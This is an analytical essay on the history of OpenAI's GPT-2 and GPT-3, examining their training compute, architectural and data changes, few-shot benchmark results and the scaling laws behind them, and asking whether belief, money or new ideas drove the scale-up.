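# The GPT-2 and GPT-3 scaling bets: was the scarce input belief and money, or new ideas?

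## The two models, the decisions behind them and the claim

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, programs that continue a piece of text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. The independent writer Gwern writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 was about 117 times larger. GPT-3 could also do a new task, such as unscrambling words or adding three-digit numbers, when given a few examples in its prompt. Researchers call this few-shot learning, and GPT-2 had shown little of it.

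The design hardly changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2, with one alteration to the architecture. Google was better placed than OpenAI to do the scaling, because it employed the people who had invented the underlying design and had more computing power. David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI and later co-led the Google Brain research group, recalled in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* that he woke up stressed every day of the GPT-3 scale-up because he assumed Google would get there first.

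The popular explanation for GPT-2 and GPT-3 is that OpenAI believed larger models would keep improving and was willing to pay to find out, while everyone else was unwilling to take the risk.

### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The model is a neural network. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, and their count is the usual measure of the model's size. All the GPT models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Each layer of a transformer uses an operation called attention to weigh the earlier tokens in a passage against one another, so a word many sentences back can still affect the prediction.

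Training consists of running text through the network and adjusting the parameters so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper on the first GPT, write the quantity to maximise as

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where the u's are tokens, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use and Θ stands for the parameters. Flip the sign and average over tokens, and the result is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, in units called nats per token. Lower is better. The first GPT reached a perplexity of 18.4 on its training corpus. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so that is a loss of about 2.9 nats, and it means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

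Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into all this. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP) or, for big runs, the petaflop/s-day: 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A rule of thumb gets close to the true total for most transformers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the adjustments. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large training runs, also counts twice as many operations for the adjustments as for the processing. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which works out to 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP by this rule. The company's own figure is 3.14 × 10²³.

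A larger model doesn't always take more compute to train, though people often confuse size with compute. Brown and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 with about 3 billion parameters. Its training took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days, the same as that of RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 Facebook model. RoBERTa-Large had about a tenth as many parameters, but its developers ran far more text through it.

### Three models and a missing number

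The parameter counts and the descriptions of the data below all come from OpenAI. The compute figures do not.

| Model | Announced | Parameters | Training data | Training compute | Origin of the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | about 0.1 billion | over 7,000 unpublished books, about 5 GB | 0.96 petaflop/s-days (8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) | OpenAI |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages, 40 GB | about 3 to 80 petaflop/s-days (2.5 × 10²⁰ to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP) | Outside estimates |
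| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia | 3,640 petaflop/s-days (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP) | OpenAI |

OpenAI published the figures behind its compute estimate for the first GPT: eight graphics processors, 30 days, 12 teraflop/s each and one-third utilisation. It gave no such figures for GPT-2, so outsiders have had to guess how long that run lasted. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, assumes 28 billion training tokens, which puts GPT-2 at the bottom of the range. That looks too low for the whole run. It also looks too high for a single pass through the data, because Brown and colleagues count only 19 billion tokens in a later, expanded version of GPT-2's corpus. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, estimates that OpenAI went through the corpus about 42 times, but calls his own numbers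 "shaky". Forty-two passes over a corpus of somewhat fewer than 19 billion tokens gives the top of the range.

GPT-3 may have used 45 times GPT-2's compute or 1,250 times. These estimates differ by a factor of nearly thirty, so any single precise multiple is a guess.

Another weakness of the 117-fold figure is that it compares OpenAI only with itself. By the time GPT-3 appeared, Nvidia had trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. GPT-3 was about ten times larger than Microsoft's model, which is the multiple Brown and colleagues claim, and they limit that claim to "non-sparse" models. A sparse model uses only a fraction of its parameters on any given token, so its parameter count is a poor guide to how much computing it needs. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) found that GPT-3 took about 45 times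 as many processor-years to train as GShard, a sparse Google model of June 2020.

GPT-3's lead is still smaller when measured by compute. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* places Meena, a Google chatbot model published earlier in 2020, above 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 used at most about three times as much. If that estimate is right, Google had already used compute on roughly this scale to train a language model before GPT-3 came out, though the network was much smaller.

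### From the transformer to GPT-3

Most dates given here for other laboratories' work come from the bibliography of *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of training runs.

- 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer. One of them, Noam Shazeer, is already talking about models with a trillion parameters. In December a group at Baidu, the Chinese search company, publishes evidence that the gains from scale are predictable.
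- June 2018: OpenAI releases GPT, which it trained on a single eight-processor machine, and names more compute and more data as a well-validated way to improve it.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2. The accompanying paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, charts performance on many tasks against model size. OpenAI withholds the full model, citing possible misuse, and in May adopts a policy of releasing larger versions in stages.
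- July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI, a deal that Latent Space traces to a demonstration of GPT-2.
- September and October 2019: Nvidia publishes Megatron-LM (8 billion parameters) and Google publishes T5 (11 billion).
- January 2020: OpenAI researchers publish scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data or compute.
- February 2020: Microsoft announces Turing-NLG (17 billion parameters).
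- May 2020: OpenAI publishes GPT-3, which it trained on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided.

That last step can fairly be called a bet. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to test whether performance would keep improving along the predicted curve. They could not afford to retrain, even though a bug had left some benchmark questions in the training data.

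There is less support in the record for the idea that OpenAI alone believed in scaling. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the GPT-2 announcement, predicts further gains from more compute and data and adds that others had published similar hypotheses. Within about a year, three companies had trained models larger than GPT-2.

### The weak claim and the strong one

Two different claims circulate about this history, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

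The weak form of the claim is that the methods largely existed already. OpenAI more or less concedes this by calling GPT-2 a direct scale-up of GPT. GPT-3 made one change to the architecture, an attention pattern that requires less compute, but *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) judges the savings negligible in models of that size. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that the new abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

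The strong form of the claim is that willingness to spend on the scaling hypothesis was the scarce input, and that capable rivals did not act first because they lacked it. The scaling hypothesis is that simple networks become steadily more capable when made larger and trained on more data with more compute. Luan comes close to the strong form when he tells Latent Space that OpenAI beat Google simply because "we took big swings and we focused". There was also real doubt to overcome. Gwern, who argues for the scaling hypothesis at length, admits that before GPT-3 he thought the curves had begun to bend and that further scaling might be hard to justify once models reached 100 billion parameters.

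The weak form of the claim can be true while the strong form is false. Even if every method was in print by 2019, rivals might have held back because they lacked engineers who could keep a very large run from failing, a forecast good enough to justify the cost, or a manager with the authority to give one project half the machines. One participant in the workshop compared training such models to large particle-accelerator experiments, which need many people with different skills. The physics behind an accelerator is also in textbooks, but building one still requires those skills as well as belief in the project.

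Luan's own account weakens the strong form of the claim, at least if "willingness" means belief, because it describes someone at Google who believed in scaling and still couldn't do it. Luan says Shazeer wanted a trillion-parameter model and knew how to scale things up. In his account, Shazeer couldn't get the hardware because Google Brain's researchers held credits for computing time, and a giant job meant persuading 19 or 20 colleagues to give up theirs.

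A defender of the strong form can answer that a company which won't concentrate its chips doesn't really believe, whatever its researchers think. Conviction can reasonably mean both giving scaling a higher chance of success than rivals do and committing a large share of one's resources accordingly. But these are two separate inputs, and a laboratory can have either without the other. Luan was also recalling the contest about four years later, and his version flatters the team he had been on.

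### A test for the scarce input

The candidates for the scarce input are methods, a forecast, money, belief and the concentration of computing power. To qualify, an input must be one that capable rivals lacked in 2019 and 2020, and its absence must explain why they held back. Lacking an input did not stop rivals if they could easily have got it or done without it.

Google and DeepMind, its sister laboratory in London, also had the raw computing power, so it was not the scarce input. By 2017 DeepMind had trained two Go-playing programs on more than 10²³ FLOP each, according to Epoch AI. Gwern's chart shows GPT-3 using only twice the estimated compute of the later program, AlphaGo Zero. GPT-2 needed far less. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, describes its training run as a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips (quoted in Willison, 2026).

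The training text wasn't the scarce input either, but for a different reason. No rival had GPT-3's exact mixture, but 60 per cent of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and Google had already built a corpus from the same archive for T5. Lacking the mixture can't have stopped a rival that was willing to take the time to download public text.

Belief is much harder to test, since most of the evidence about what people inside Google thought in 2019 consists of recollections by people who already know the outcome. Rivals went from 8 to 11 to 17 billion parameters in about five months, but none took the next tenfold step before May 2020. Why they didn't is a narrower question than why nobody else believed in scale, and it is the one that needs explaining.

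## What GPT-2 and GPT-3 inherited and what was new

Methods are the easiest of the candidate inputs to check, because OpenAI published a paper on each model describing what had changed. The network changed very little. Most of the new work went into the training text and into getting a very large network to train at all, so how we judge OpenAI's methods depends on how much credit that kind of work deserves.

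### The inheritance

The oldest part of the recipe is the objective of predicting each token from the tokens before it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* traces it to Jelinek and Mercer in 1980 and to Bengio and colleagues in 2003. Pretraining, which means training on unlabelled text before training on a particular task, is more recent. Around 2013 researchers pretrained word vectors, lists of numbers that each represent one word. In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le pretrained a whole recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder improved on that approach in 2018 with ULMFiT. The first GPT then replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, as did Google's BERT later that year.

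Even the size of GPT-2 had a precedent. Brown and colleagues point to a recurrent language model from 2016 with over a billion parameters.

These pretrained systems still needed fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled examples of the task at hand, often thousands of them. OpenAI's main conceptual departure with GPT-2 was to leave this step out. A general system has to know which task to do, so the quantity to model is

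P(output | input, task)

and not just P(output | input). McCann and colleagues had shown in 2018 that the task could simply be part of the text, for example an instruction to translate, followed by an English sentence and then a French one. They trained on labelled data in that format. OpenAI's researchers speculated that the web already contained enough demonstrations of this sort, and that a large enough model would pick up the tasks because doing so helps it to predict the text.

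OpenAI's researchers argued that a model that perfectly predicted a body of text would also predict the answers to any questions in it, because those answers are part of the text. This leaves open whether training can get close enough to perfect prediction for a model to learn such tasks. In their preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models did learn this way, but much more slowly than models trained on labelled examples.

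### Changes for GPT-2

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* describes its network in seven sentences and a four-row table. The changes to the network are easier to follow with a little more detail about the transformer. Each layer has two parts, an attention step and a small feedforward network that processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to a running total for the token, which passes up through all the layers.

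OpenAI moved the layer normalisation, an operation that rescales a token's numbers to a standard range. The first GPT rescaled the running total each time a part of the network added its output to it. GPT-2 normalises only the copy of the total that goes into each part, and adds one more normalisation at the end. The total itself passes from layer to layer without being rescaled, which makes deep networks easier to train. OpenAI notes that the arrangement resembles a 2016 design for residual networks, which also add up their layers' outputs.

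The running total also grows with depth. If N parts each add an independent number of typical size σ, the total has typical size σ√N. OpenAI therefore multiplied the starting weights of those parts by 1/√N, which keeps the total at about σ at any depth. GPT-2 has 48 layers with two additions each, so the factor is about one-tenth if N counts every addition.

GPT-2 also changed how text is split into tokens. Byte pair encoding, an existing method, builds a vocabulary by starting from single symbols and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbours. Most implementations started from Unicode characters, but there are more than 130,000 of those, and a typical vocabulary had room for only 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-2 starts from the 256 possible bytes instead. Merging bytes purely by frequency wasted slots on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so OpenAI blocked merges between different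 categories of character, with an exception for spaces. The final vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and can represent any string, so OpenAI could test the model on any dataset.

GPT-2 can also look back over 1,024 tokens, twice as many as the first GPT.

WebText, the training corpus, was arguably more original than any of this. Common Crawl was far larger than any existing corpus for language models, but researchers who had tried it complained that much of it was unintelligible, and OpenAI's first experiments had the same problem. Paying people to sort through the web would have been far too expensive, so OpenAI used Reddit votes as a free filter. It collected every page linked from a Reddit post with at least three karma (roughly, net upvotes). This produced 45 million links, and OpenAI then removed duplicates and cleaned the data, leaving 8 million documents. It was a good idea, but anyone who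 read the paragraph describing it could have done the same.

### Changes for GPT-3

The network changed even less from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-3 doubles the maximum passage length again, to 2,048 tokens, and alternates dense attention layers with sparse ones. In a dense layer, each token attends to all the tokens before it, so the work grows with the square of the passage's length. In a sparse layer, each token attends to only some of them, mostly its neighbours. The pattern resembles the Sparse Transformer, which OpenAI researchers published in 2019. It saves almost no compute in a model of GPT-3's size, because attention typically accounts for less than 10 per cent of the total, and Brown and colleagues leave attention out of their estimates.

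The data needed more thought, because WebText was too small. OpenAI went back to Common Crawl and trained a simple classifier to tell good pages from bad. The good examples were WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of web books, and the bad examples were unfiltered Common Crawl. The classifier gives each page a score between 0 and 1, and OpenAI kept the page if a random draw from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9 came out higher than one minus the score. In the software that OpenAI used, this works out as

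probability of keeping a page = (2 − score)⁻⁹

The filter always keeps a page with a score of 1. It keeps about 42 per cent of pages that score 0.9, under 3 per cent of those that score 0.5, and about 1 in 500 of those that score 0. OpenAI deliberately let a few low-scoring pages through so that the data would include some text unlike the reference collections. The filter reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI also removed near-duplicate documents, which shrank the data by a further 10 per cent on average.

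The last step was to mix the sources in proportions that OpenAI set by its own judgement of their quality.

| Source | Share of training text | Tokens available | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (an expanded WebText) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

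During training, GPT-3 saw a typical WebText2 page between six and seven times as often as a typical Common Crawl page. Brown and colleagues accepted a little memorisation in exchange for better text. They report that the filter lowered the loss on several kinds of text outside the training data, but do not say by how much.

GPT-3 was also too large to fit on one processor. At two bytes per parameter, its 175 billion parameters occupy 350 gigabytes. The Nvidia V100 processors that OpenAI used had at most 32 gigabytes of memory each, so it would take eleven just to hold the model, before counting the working memory that training needs. OpenAI put different layers on different processors and also divided the individual matrix multiplications within a layer. Every split makes processors wait for data from one another, and a poor layout leaves expensive hardware idle.

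Batch size also had to grow. Training adjusts the parameters once per batch of text. The adjustments have to happen one after another, but many processors can split the text within a batch. GPT-2's batches held about half a million tokens. At that size, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would have required nearly 600,000 adjustments. GPT-3's batches grew to 3.2 million tokens, which cut the number to roughly 100,000.

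A batch can be wastefully large. Each example gives a slightly different adjustment to the model, and training uses the average. If the adjustments vary a lot, averaging more of them gives a better direction, but if they are mostly similar, the extra examples add little. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had developed a measure of this variation, the gradient noise scale, which indicates how large a batch can usefully be. Brown and colleagues measured it during training and used it to guide their choice of batch size. This was very useful because they couldn't afford to train GPT-3 twice.

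OpenAI also chose not to use several newer ideas in GPT-3. Brown and colleagues call the algorithmic innovation of the previous two years "enormous" and give examples, including models that read a passage in both directions and new ways of shuffling or corrupting the text during training. They think these ideas would very likely have improved GPT-3 on many tasks, but they left them out partly to avoid making a complicated project more so.

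### The size arithmetic

Two numbers, the count of layers and the width, account for almost all of a GPT model's parameters. The width is how many values the network uses to represent each token. The attention step in each layer has four square matrices of width × width. The feedforward network expands the token's values to four times the width and then shrinks them back, which takes two more matrices of 4 × width² each. That makes 4 + 8 = 12, and so

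parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

GPT-2 has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so the rule gives 12 × 48 × 1,600² ≈ 1.47 billion parameters. The embedding table, which turns each of the 50,257 tokens into 1,600 values, adds another 0.08 billion. The total is within about 1 per cent of the 1.542 billion that OpenAI reported.

GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the rule gives 12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 173.9 billion parameters. Adding the embeddings gives 174.6 billion, which matches the figure in Brown and colleagues' compute table and is rounded to 175 billion in headlines.

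From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the number of layers doubled and the width grew by a factor of 7.68. The parameter count is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, so it grew about 118-fold (2 × 7.68²). All of that growth came from changing two settings in a design OpenAI already had. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* describes GPT-2 as "functionally similar" to GPT-3.

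Brown and colleagues chose each model's shape, including this particular pair of numbers, to run efficiently and spread work evenly across the processors, not from any deep theory. They could do this because earlier results suggested that the loss depends little on the exact shape.

### Few-shot learning

Brown and colleagues tested each model in three ways. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contains only a description of the task. The one-shot setting adds one worked example, and the few-shot setting adds as many as fit, usually between 10 and 100. The model's parameters stay fixed in all three settings.

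OpenAI had already done something similar with GPT-2. The researchers filled the prompt with pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign to get translations, and with sample questions and answers to get short answers to factual questions. The results were poor. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* reports that GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1 per cent of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real queries. With GPT-3, OpenAI tested whether this weak ability would grow with model size.

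It grew a great deal on most tasks. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight models. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions that the model has to answer from memory. In LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage, which can be worked out only from the whole passage.

| Parameters | TriviaQA, few-shot | Natural Questions, few-shot | LAMBADA, zero-shot | LAMBADA, few-shot |
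|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 1.7 | 42.7 | 22.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 9.7 | 63.6 | 57.0 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 21.0 | 72.5 | 81.3 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 29.9 | 76.2 | 86.4 |

The LAMBADA columns are the most interesting. Examples in the prompt cut the smallest model's score by about half, but they raised GPT-3's by ten points. The examples show that the answer is always a single word that completes the sentence, and only the larger models could make use of the hint. (Some LAMBADA passages had leaked into the training data, but the score barely moves without them.)

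Part of the improvement came from better prompting, which required no extra training. With examples in its prompt, OpenAI's model of 2.7 billion parameters scored 78.1 per cent on LAMBADA. The previous record was 68.0 per cent, set by Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which was about six times as large, with 17 billion parameters.

Arithmetic improved suddenly. The 13-billion-parameter model got only about half of two-digit additions and subtractions right, and fewer than one in ten of the harder problems. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2 per cent of the three-digit ones. The team searched the training data for the three-digit additions in its test and found only 17 of 2,000, so memorization doesn't explain the score.

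GPT-3 also plainly failed at some tasks. WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gets half the answers right. GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent, and Brown and colleagues couldn't get a good result with any of the phrasings they tried. BERT-Large, about one five-hundredth of the size, scored 69.6 per cent after fine-tuning. ANLI tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. On its hardest round, the seven smaller models all scored about 33 per cent, the same as guessing, and GPT-3 reached only 40 per cent. Brown and colleagues suspect that a model that reads only from left to right is at a disadvantage when it has to compare two pieces of text. If so, the remedy was to have the model read in both directions, which was one of the published ideas they had left out.

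GPT-3, like GPT-2, was trained only to predict the next token, with no separate stage for learning from examples. Brown and colleagues suggest that its few-shot learning ability comes from the training text. A web page may repeat the same small task many times, as a vocabulary list does, and a model that picks up the pattern will predict the rest of the page better. Training on ordinary text can therefore reward learning from examples, even if nobody planned it.

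"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" leaves open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the prompt or recognises tasks it met in training. It must have learned to translate in training, but it seems more likely to have learned some of the artificial puzzles from the prompt. In one of these, GPT-3 had to recover a word after a random punctuation mark or space had been inserted between its letters. It solved 8 per cent of these puzzles from instructions alone, 45 per cent after one example and 67 per cent after a hundred.

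The eight models are good evidence about the effect of size. All of them trained on the same 300 billion tokens with the same vocabulary and type of network, so neither the Common Crawl filter nor the new attention pattern can explain why TriviaQA scores rose from 7 to 71 per cent as the models grew. The larger models also used more compute, but no new ideas.

Comparisons between GPT-2 and GPT-3 are much less controlled. The French-to-English translation score rose from 11.5 to 39.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, but the training data had also changed. OpenAI filtered non-English pages out of GPT-2's data because it feared a small model would have no capacity to spare for them, and it left them in for GPT-3.

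The closest thing to a fair test of the changes other than size is to compare GPT-2 with the GPT-3 model that has 1.3 billion parameters, which is slightly smaller. On Natural Questions, GPT-2 scored 4.1 per cent and the GPT-3 model 9.7. The extra data, longer context and other changes may therefore have roughly doubled the score at a given size, and growing to 175 billion parameters then tripled it. The comparison is rough, because the two tests may have used different questions and different numbers of examples. Training compute was probably similar. Brown and colleagues put GPT-2's at "tens of petaflop/s-days" and the smaller GPT-3 model's at 27.5. Their figure for GPT-2, though loose, would also rule out the lowest outside estimates of its compute.

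### Does engineering count as invention?

David Luan, one of GPT-2's six authors, told Latent Space that he and Alec Radford thought their model section might be the shortest in any respectable machine-learning paper. They expected veterans of the field to hate it: "They're going to say no novelty." Luan thinks too many papers dress up simple ideas in mathematical language, and that OpenAI did well to stop caring about seeming novel.

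The field usually looks for a new design or a new training objective. By that standard, the complaint would have been fair, and fairer still for GPT-3, but the standard ignores most of what OpenAI's staff did. The GPT-3 paper lists what each of its 31 authors contributed. By a count of that list, 16 of them worked on the training infrastructure, on splitting the model, on the clusters or on low-level code for the processors. OpenAI put a lot of talent into this work, which suggests it was not all routine.

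The gradient noise scale and the Sparse Transformer were clearly inventions, and using Reddit votes to select web pages was a new idea too, if a modest one. That doesn't make any of them the scarce input. OpenAI published all three before it trained GPT-3, and Google's researchers could read them, so these inventions can't explain why competitors stayed behind.

The better candidate is what OpenAI didn't publish. Luan told Latent Space that people who work at the largest scale pick up "really hard won knowledge", much of which never appears in print and would not fit the form of an academic paper. In his view, this knowledge is what separates one scaling programme from another. It is usually called tacit knowledge, meaning practical know-how that people learn by doing and mostly don't write down. In the GPT-3 paper, for example, Brown and colleagues explain in just a few sentences how they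 split the model across processors. An engineer at another company would learn from them that the network can be split by depth and width, but would still have to work out where to make the cuts.

Luan's claim is hard to check because it concerns knowledge that was mostly unpublished. He also had an interest in making it, since he had that knowledge and was running a company that depended on it. The claim is still plausible, because some of the teams that later copied GPT-3 struggled to keep their training runs from failing even though they had the published method.

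A lack of tacit knowledge is a less convincing explanation for why rivals didn't try. People acquire that knowledge by training very large models, and before GPT-3 nobody at OpenAI had trained a dense language model of 175 billion parameters either. Lacking it could have made a rival's attempt slow or unsuccessful, but a rival that never tried was missing something else. OpenAI may have had a head start. Luan recalls that its supercomputing team worked closely with Nvidia's engineers to get the most out of Nvidia's chips. But Google designed its own chips, and by late 2019 it had used them to train a language model with 11 billion parameters.

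## The scaling laws that turned a large run into a forecast

OpenAI could afford to train GPT-3 only once, so it had good reason to want a forecast of the result. Between 2017 and early 2020, three research groups published formulas for predicting a large network's performance from the results of much smaller ones. If OpenAI had such a formula and its rivals didn't, the scarce input may have been a forecast, and the bet seems to have required much less faith.

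### How to make a scaling law

Researchers train several small models, each with more compute than the last, and record the loss each one reaches. They plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes, where equal steps multiply a quantity by the same factor. If the points lie on a straight line, they extend it to forecast the loss of a larger run before paying for it.

A straight line on these axes is a power law:

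loss = a × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is the training compute, a is the loss at one unit of compute, and the exponent b sets how steeply the line falls. Multiplying the compute by k multiplies the loss by k⁻ᵇ, wherever you start on the line. Researchers fit the same kind of law to the number of parameters or the amount of data.

The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the line continues past the last point. It must eventually flatten, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reduce its loss to zero.

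### Baidu's curves

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls as the training data grows. The Baidu team used about 50 years of processor time. For each of four kinds of task, they took leading published network designs and cut a shuffled training set into portions, each about twice as large as the last. They searched for the network size that did best with each portion, always testing on the same held-out examples.

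The points fell on straight lines for every task, but the slopes differed widely. The last column below is calculated from the exponent b, because halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | loss | 0.066 | about 36,000 times as much |
| Predicting characters | loss | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
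| German-to-English translation | wrong tokens | 0.128 | about 220 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Image classification | wrong labels | 0.309 | about 9 times |

Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so all of these were disappointing, and the exponent for language was the worst. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need much more data to become much more accurate. A reader in 2017 could easily have taken this as a reason to work on something else.

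The same experiments also gave a reason to scale up. Hestness and colleagues tried two very different recurrent designs for predicting words and got almost the same slope from both. A better design lowered the whole line by a fixed proportion but did not make it steeper. When some of their larger language models drifted above the line, the researchers blamed bad tuning, and adjusting the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap.

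They also suggested using such curves to work out how much computing power a given accuracy would require. But they plotted error against data, not computing power, and their biggest experiments often ran out of memory.

### OpenAI's law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the loss to compute directly. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of WebText2, the expanded version of GPT-2's corpus. They left the embedding table out of their parameter counts, because the trend was much cleaner without it. Their three basic laws, with N for parameters, D for training tokens and C for compute in petaflop/s-days, are:

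- loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, when only the model's size holds it back
- loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, when only the data does
- loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, when only compute does and the laboratory spends it efficiently

The compute trend held across eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. The type of network mattered more, because recurrent networks did as well as transformers on the first tokens of a passage but worse on later ones. OpenAI's forecast therefore depended on the transformer, which Google had invented.

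Kaplan and colleagues then asked whether a fixed compute budget is better spent training a large model briefly or a small one for a long time. They found that large models learn more from each token, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." As compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73, while the data grows only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, you would train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text. You would also stop training while the loss was still about 10 per cent above the level that the model would eventually reach.

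Kaplan and colleagues also worked out where their laws had to fail. Under their rule for allocating compute, data grows so slowly that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two lines cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They called these values highly uncertain, by as much as a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so OpenAI was extrapolating to within a factor of three of the point where its own researchers expected the laws to fail. Given the uncertainty, the laws could have failed before GPT-3's scale. Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no solid theory of why the laws held, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

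### The forecast for GPT-3

The line in the GPT-3 paper, as Gwern quotes it, is

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

At 3,640 petaflop/s-days, this line gives a loss of 2.57 × 0.675, or about 1.73 nats per token. It was published with GPT-3's results, so it can't prove that anyone predicted them. But the compute law that Kaplan and colleagues published four months earlier gives about 1.76 for the same compute, assuming OpenAI used it efficiently. Brown and colleagues report that the trend continued for another two orders of magnitude with "only a slight (if any) departure".

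The table shows what the line promises at different budgets. The last column restates the loss as perplexity.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 2.06 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.84 | 6.3 |
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.65 | 5.2 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.048, or 0.895. If the price of computing stays the same, spending ten times as much therefore lowers the loss by about a tenth. A laboratory that doubled its compute every year would lower its loss by only about 3 per cent a year. Starting from a loss of 2.2, the first year's gain would be about 0.07 nats, and Kaplan and colleagues found that two runs of the same model can differ by about 0.02 through chance. Halving the loss would take nearly 1.9 million times as much compute.

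These numbers understate the benefit of a lower loss. The loss is an average over every token, and some important mistakes hardly affect it. Gwern gives the example of a model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random after a woman's name. Any reader would notice, but fixing the mistake would lower the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Kaplan and colleagues point out that part of the loss may also be noise that no model can remove. If so, a small fall in the total could be a large share of the reduction that is still possible.

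### Did GPT-3 halve GPT-2's loss?

Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, but he appears to have mixed units. He takes the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 on held-out web text, which gives 3.32 bits. The 1.73 comes from OpenAI's formula, which gives loss in nats, based on the natural logarithm. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so in nats the loss fell from 2.30 to 1.73, about a quarter.

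The size law supports this reading. For a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, it predicts a loss of about 2.30 nats.

Even a quarter is only approximate, because the two figures come from different test text and the 1.73 is a point on a fitted line, not a measurement. A fairer comparison uses only models from the GPT-3 series. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an analysis of GPT-3's benchmark scores, puts the loss of the GPT-2-sized model in that series at 2.2. From there to 1.73 is a fall of about 21 per cent. (The formula gives almost the same starting point, 2.19, for the 27.5 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI spent on the smaller model.)

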